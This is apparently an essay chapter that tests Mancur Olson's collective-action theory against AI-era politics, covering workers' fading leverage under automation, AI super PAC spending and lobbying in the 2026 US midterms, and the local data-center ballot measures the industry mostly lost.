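A group has to notice its loss and organize before its leverage runs out. Suppose a loss becomes obvious in year eight, organizing takes five years, and employers can manage without the group from year ten. The group will be organized in year thirteen, three years too late. Noticing the loss earlier, organizing faster, or making the leverage last longer would each help.

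Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect this order of events. In a simplified projection inspired by economists' simulations, wages rise while AI automates part of the work, then collapse before AI can do all of it. Workers would have the most leverage while their pay was rising, when they had the least reason to use it. Economic growth could also hide the change from everyone else. The projection is an illustration rather than a forecast, and wages in a particular occupation could fall from the start.

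Loss of skill makes the problem worse because the skill is part of the group's leverage. A hospital has to listen to doctors who can read scans safely without the AI tool. If the doctors wait until tests prove they have lost that ability, threatening to work without the tool will alarm patients more than it puts pressure on the hospital.

Hollywood's writers avoided the trap in 2023 by striking about five months after the release of ChatGPT, when studios still couldn't make a season of television without them. They could move so early because they already had a union and a contract that was about to expire, and the accounting graduates have neither.

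A group can also exchange fading leverage for something more durable. In 1960, dockworkers on the American West Coast let employers bring in labor-saving machinery in return for a fund of about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Containers later eliminated much of the work, but the union had made the deal while employers still needed its agreement. The Hollywood contracts give shorter protection. Both expire in 2030, and the writers' and actors' leverage will then depend on what the studios still need from them.

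## Testing the method on the 2026 American votes over AI

In 2026, Americans elected a Congress after AI companies and investors had spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign, and dozens of towns voted directly on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. These votes are a useful test of Olson's theory because a few rich donors and a very large public both had a lot to gain or lose.

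### What Olson's theory predicts

Applied to these votes, the theory suggests four things:

- A handful of firms and investors will pay for most of the industry's campaign, because each has enough at stake to come out ahead.
- People across the country who expect to lose from AI will raise very little money of their own.
- Neighbors of a planned data center will organize better than the national public.
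- The industry will do better on narrow questions that few people follow than on questions the whole country is arguing about.

Olson's theory explains who pays for a campaign, not who wins the election. The figure in step one, that $10 million would move the odds by 10 percentage points, was only an assumption. If money has less effect than that, an industry can solve its free-rider problem completely and still lose.

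### A few donors on the industry's side

Leading the Future is the largest network of AI super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

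The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports the network's own, milder description, which is that it supports regulating AI but thinks Congress should take the lead. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a weak federal law that overrode state laws would fit both.

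Gifts of this size make sense under Olson's logic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by a group that wants tighter limits on political money, puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. A $100 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the value of one of these companies by 0.01%. An investor who owned 1% of the company could give $25 million and profit if the gift raised its value by more than 0.25%.

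The companies also lobby, and can keep doing so after the election. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a larger figure, $20 million for January to March, because it covers 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations. Some of that money presumably went on issues other than AI.

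Lobbying totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for. The $7.5 million includes spending by Anthropic, which supports some regulation, though POGO quotes an AI safety campaigner as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Public First and Anthropic's money

The Public First network started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, and campaigns for stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money doesn't go toward elections.

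This condition may limit less than it appears to, because if Anthropic's money pays for staff and research, other donors' money can go to campaign ads. Brown and colleagues describe the groups that supported Public First's best-known candidate as partly funded by Anthropic.

The industry's split is compatible with Olson's theory, since each firm can pay for the rules it prefers. Anthropic may want rules because it worries about dangerous AI, because rules that bind its competitors would help its business, or both. Either way, Public First is the kind of patron-funded stand-in described in step five.

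Workers seem to have contributed very little money under their own name. The closest case is the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. It spent $612,000 against a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, and the Democratic incumbent kept his seat.

### The fight over one seat in Manhattan

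The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan.

Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than Stan's figures imply. Stan's figures may include money from allies such as Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who had pledged $3.5 million to help Bores.

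Bores came second. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) reported that he lost to Lasher, another state assemblyman. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a candidate who clearly shared its views. Public First spent nearly twice as much and lost. One primary can't show how much either side's ads mattered.

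Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about influencing other legislators. Bores warned that the attacks would deter them from regulating AI. A legislator who has seen $8 million spent against a colleague might drop a bill, and no public record would show why. But the money also drew attention to AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, quotes Bores as saying afterward that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

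### Safe seats, then defeats

After the primaries, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that cryptocurrency super PACs give small amounts to near-certain winners to reward loyalty and to be able to boast about their success rate. Leading the Future's spending on safe seats may have had the same purpose.

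The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive November race lost. Two of its super PACs backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million, perhaps because the two used filings from different dates.

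Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed losing Republican candidates for the Senate in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 opposing a Republican congressman who lost his seat to a Democrat. In October, before these results, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

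The published totals for all this spending vary widely because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together, of which about $170 million was cryptocurrency money | White |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups on both sides, including money not yet spent | Campaign Legal Center |
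| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future's spending on the whole general election | Stan |

Subtracting the cryptocurrency money from the $250 million leaves about $80 million, close to Stan's figure. The most dramatic defeat of the night was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat against more than $64 million in spending. That money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the defeat is weak evidence about AI money.

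### Forty-one local votes

On November 3, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the industry lost 40 of them. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, counts at least 50 such measures in 13 states over the whole year. The industry also lost all six held before November, and three more were due in December.

Of the 50 measures, 24 were bans or temporary pauses, ten were nonbinding advisory questions, nine concerned a specific project, and seven set rules for approval or zoning. Many of the bans applied only to sites that would draw more than 25 megawatts, which covers the very large ones built for AI and cloud computing.

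The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. They also approved an outright ban, as did voters in several other Ohio towns listed in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

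Residents started most of these votes. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures in September, 31 of which had reached the ballot through citizen petitions. Petitioning is harder to explain with Olson's theory than voting is, because somebody has to give up evenings to collect signatures for a ban that will benefit the whole town.

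### Why a town can organize

A town is a large group by Olson's standards, but a few of its residents may have a great deal at stake. Suppose, in an invented example, that a campaign for a local ban costs $20,000 and raises its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. For a family next to the site whose house would lose $50,000 in value if the ban failed, the campaign has an expected benefit of $10,000. Three such families could split the cost and come out ahead, even if the other 20,000 residents paid nothing. Since they live on the same road, they could agree to this quickly.

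Petitions also need far fewer people in a town than in a state. Backers of a proposed statewide ban on large data centers in Ohio needed 413,487 signatures by July 1, about 3.5% of the state's population, and didn't get them. If a city the size of Piqua required the same share, 700 signatures would be enough, and a few dozen volunteers could collect them.

The costs of a data center are also easy to see, even for residents who don't understand AI. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and the noise of cooling systems and generators. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) interviewed Jamil Davis, who went door to door in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter. Davis said people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time.

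Local government gives opponents somewhere to meet. A developer usually needs a permit or a rezoning, and officials have to discuss it at a public meeting announced in advance. Opponents who attend can see who else objects.

Finally, voting on these measures took almost no extra effort, because people who had already come to vote for Congress only had to answer one more question. A few committed residents had done the hard work of getting that question onto the ballot.

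Some campaigners had help from outside their town. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots movement, supported charter changes in ten cities and villages, and all ten succeeded. Several of the Ohio measures passed with about 70% of the vote or more. Campaigners could also learn from earlier fights. *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes an April vote in Port Washington, a city of about 12,000, that appears to have been the first of its kind. Voters there approved a rule requiring their consent for tax incentives, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation.

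### The walkout

The "Freeze AI" walkout on October 20 had few of these advantages. Its national sponsor was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national unions had launched in August. The Massachusetts AI Action Network sponsored the Boston event. The organizers demanded a national freeze on AI development and more public say in how companies develop AI and governments regulate it.

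KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) says that activists took part across 50 cities and college campuses, but that only about two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. There seems to be no reliable count of national turnout, and one small Tuesday rally may not be typical.

The low turnout in San Francisco is still what Olson would expect. A student who travels to a rally gives up several hours, and a freeze would benefit her just as much if she stayed away. A resident of Piqua could vote against one building in his own city without making a separate trip. The rally's demand for a freeze was also much broader, so it was more likely to put off people who use AI themselves.

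A national movement could still grow. Irreplaceable was about two months old, and its founders include union leaders who may be able to reach members through existing organizations.

The organizers' statements about jobs and democracy are also closer to the losses compared in step four than anything on the data center ballots. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) lists jobs and democracy among the speakers' expected subjects, along with the economy, the environment and public safety.

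### How much of the result was about AI

Democrats won control of Congress in November, which makes the congressional results hard to interpret. In close Senate races, the AI groups' losing candidates were all Republicans. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans backed by either side of the industry's dispute lost in the closest races. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of AI regulation, Republicans with money from Public First should have done noticeably better. In Alabama, a Republican lost in a district redrawn to favor his party, even though Public First had supported him with $960,000 in his primary.

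The Democratic wave explains much less about the local measures. It might have brought out more voters who dislike big technology companies, but that can hardly account for 40 results out of 41. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, and many of them must have been Republicans.

Anger over electricity bills is a stronger rival explanation. Georgia elects the commission that regulates its utilities. Ruddock reports that bills became a major issue in the 2025 special elections, when Democrats gained two of the commission's five seats. In November 2026 they won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. Some of these voters probably cared about their bills and had no particular opinion on AI.

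An NBC News exit poll suggests that the issue mattered to more voters than those who live near data centers. According to Stanciuc, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, so the answers don't distinguish voters who fear for their jobs from those who object to a substation. People asked about a single issue may also exaggerate its importance to their vote.

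### Three ways to read the votes

Some good evidence supports the view that Olson's theory failed. A dispersed public beat some of the richest companies in the world in town after town, and volunteers did a lot of work for benefits they couldn't keep to themselves. His claim that large groups won't act without private rewards or compulsion looks too strong, as it did when most public employees kept paying union dues.

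But the theory was designed to explain who funds a campaign, not who wins it, and it did well on that question despite the defeats. A very small number of donors funded the industry's side, and the most prominent national opposition also depended on rich donors, some of them from the same industry.

A second reading is that the theory held because the local harm was concentrated. Opponents won in towns, while the statewide petition in Ohio missed its target and the San Francisco rally drew two dozen people. This reading fits the example of the three families well, but it doesn't explain why voters far from any proposed site were also hostile. In the exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and many of them can't have lived in a place where one was planned.

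This reading can also become impossible to refute. If we label groups concentrated or diffuse according to whether they organized, we repeat the mistake Olson found in Truman's potential groups. To avoid it, we have to say in advance who has a concentrated stake. For example, if the reading is right, people living within a mile or two of a proposed site should have collected more of the signatures and given more of the money than people across town, and campaign records could settle whether they did.

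The third reading is that public attention overrode money. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He argued that under "quiet politics", when the public wasn't paying attention, managers usually got the rules they wanted because they had the best lobbyists and legislators deferred to their expertise. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians have to worry about voters, and managers lose much of that advantage. Culpepper thought lobbying and deference mattered more to business power than campaign donations.

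The AI super PACs' behavior in 2026 fits this closely. They spent heavily in a primary, which made AI more prominent, and then retreated to safe seats as the public turned against data centers. The three companies in POGO's count increased their lobbying by 23% in one quarter. We would expect this from an industry shifting its effort to less visible channels, but the number of AI bills in Congress could also explain the increase.

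The most plausible account combines the last two readings, because attention alone can't explain how the signatures were collected. Residents with a lot at stake, and a few committed helpers, did the organizing. Wider public anger then gave them large majorities and made their cause attractive to politicians. This is good news for the neighbors of data centers, but it suggests that the industry could recover much of its influence once legislators start negotiating details that few voters will follow.

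### What the votes left out

None of the 50 local measures dealt with lost skill or economic relevance. A ban on data centers in Piqua doesn't affect an AI tool in a hospital there, because the computers that run it can be in another state. If enough places refused data centers, AI might spread more slowly everywhere and give people more time to organize. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. But companies could build in the remaining states or abroad, and a town that keeps a data center out may just shift the noise and water use to another town.

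The measures strengthened people's voice in one narrow way, since some of them require voters' consent for large projects. The recall in Piqua is also evidence that officials still fear votes, whatever happens to taxes and jobs later. Neither would help the bus driver if his state came to rely on taxes from AI companies and stopped answering his letters, because a town's power to reject a building gives it no comparable control over how a distant government treats its citizens.

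Most of what has followed the votes so far is promises. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated the governor of Texas, campaigned for a pause on data centers until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Her opponent had already told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data center permits. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want a pause. Maine's current governor vetoed one, and MultiState says communities around the country turned to local ballots after that veto.

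States had begun to legislate before the election. The National Conference of State Legislatures (2026) lists laws on very large electricity users in Maryland, Oregon, Minnesota, Utah and Idaho, and says that in 2025 states began to consider bills requiring data centers to report their energy and water use. These small steps, of the kind Lindblom favored, respond to the harms that residents complained about.

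The next votes will take a while. The Texas legislative session that could pass Hinojosa's laws ends in mid-2027, and backers of the statewide ban in Ohio are aiming for November 2027. A Massachusetts initiative would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data center before it could get a permit, but the initiative can't reach the ballot until November 2028.
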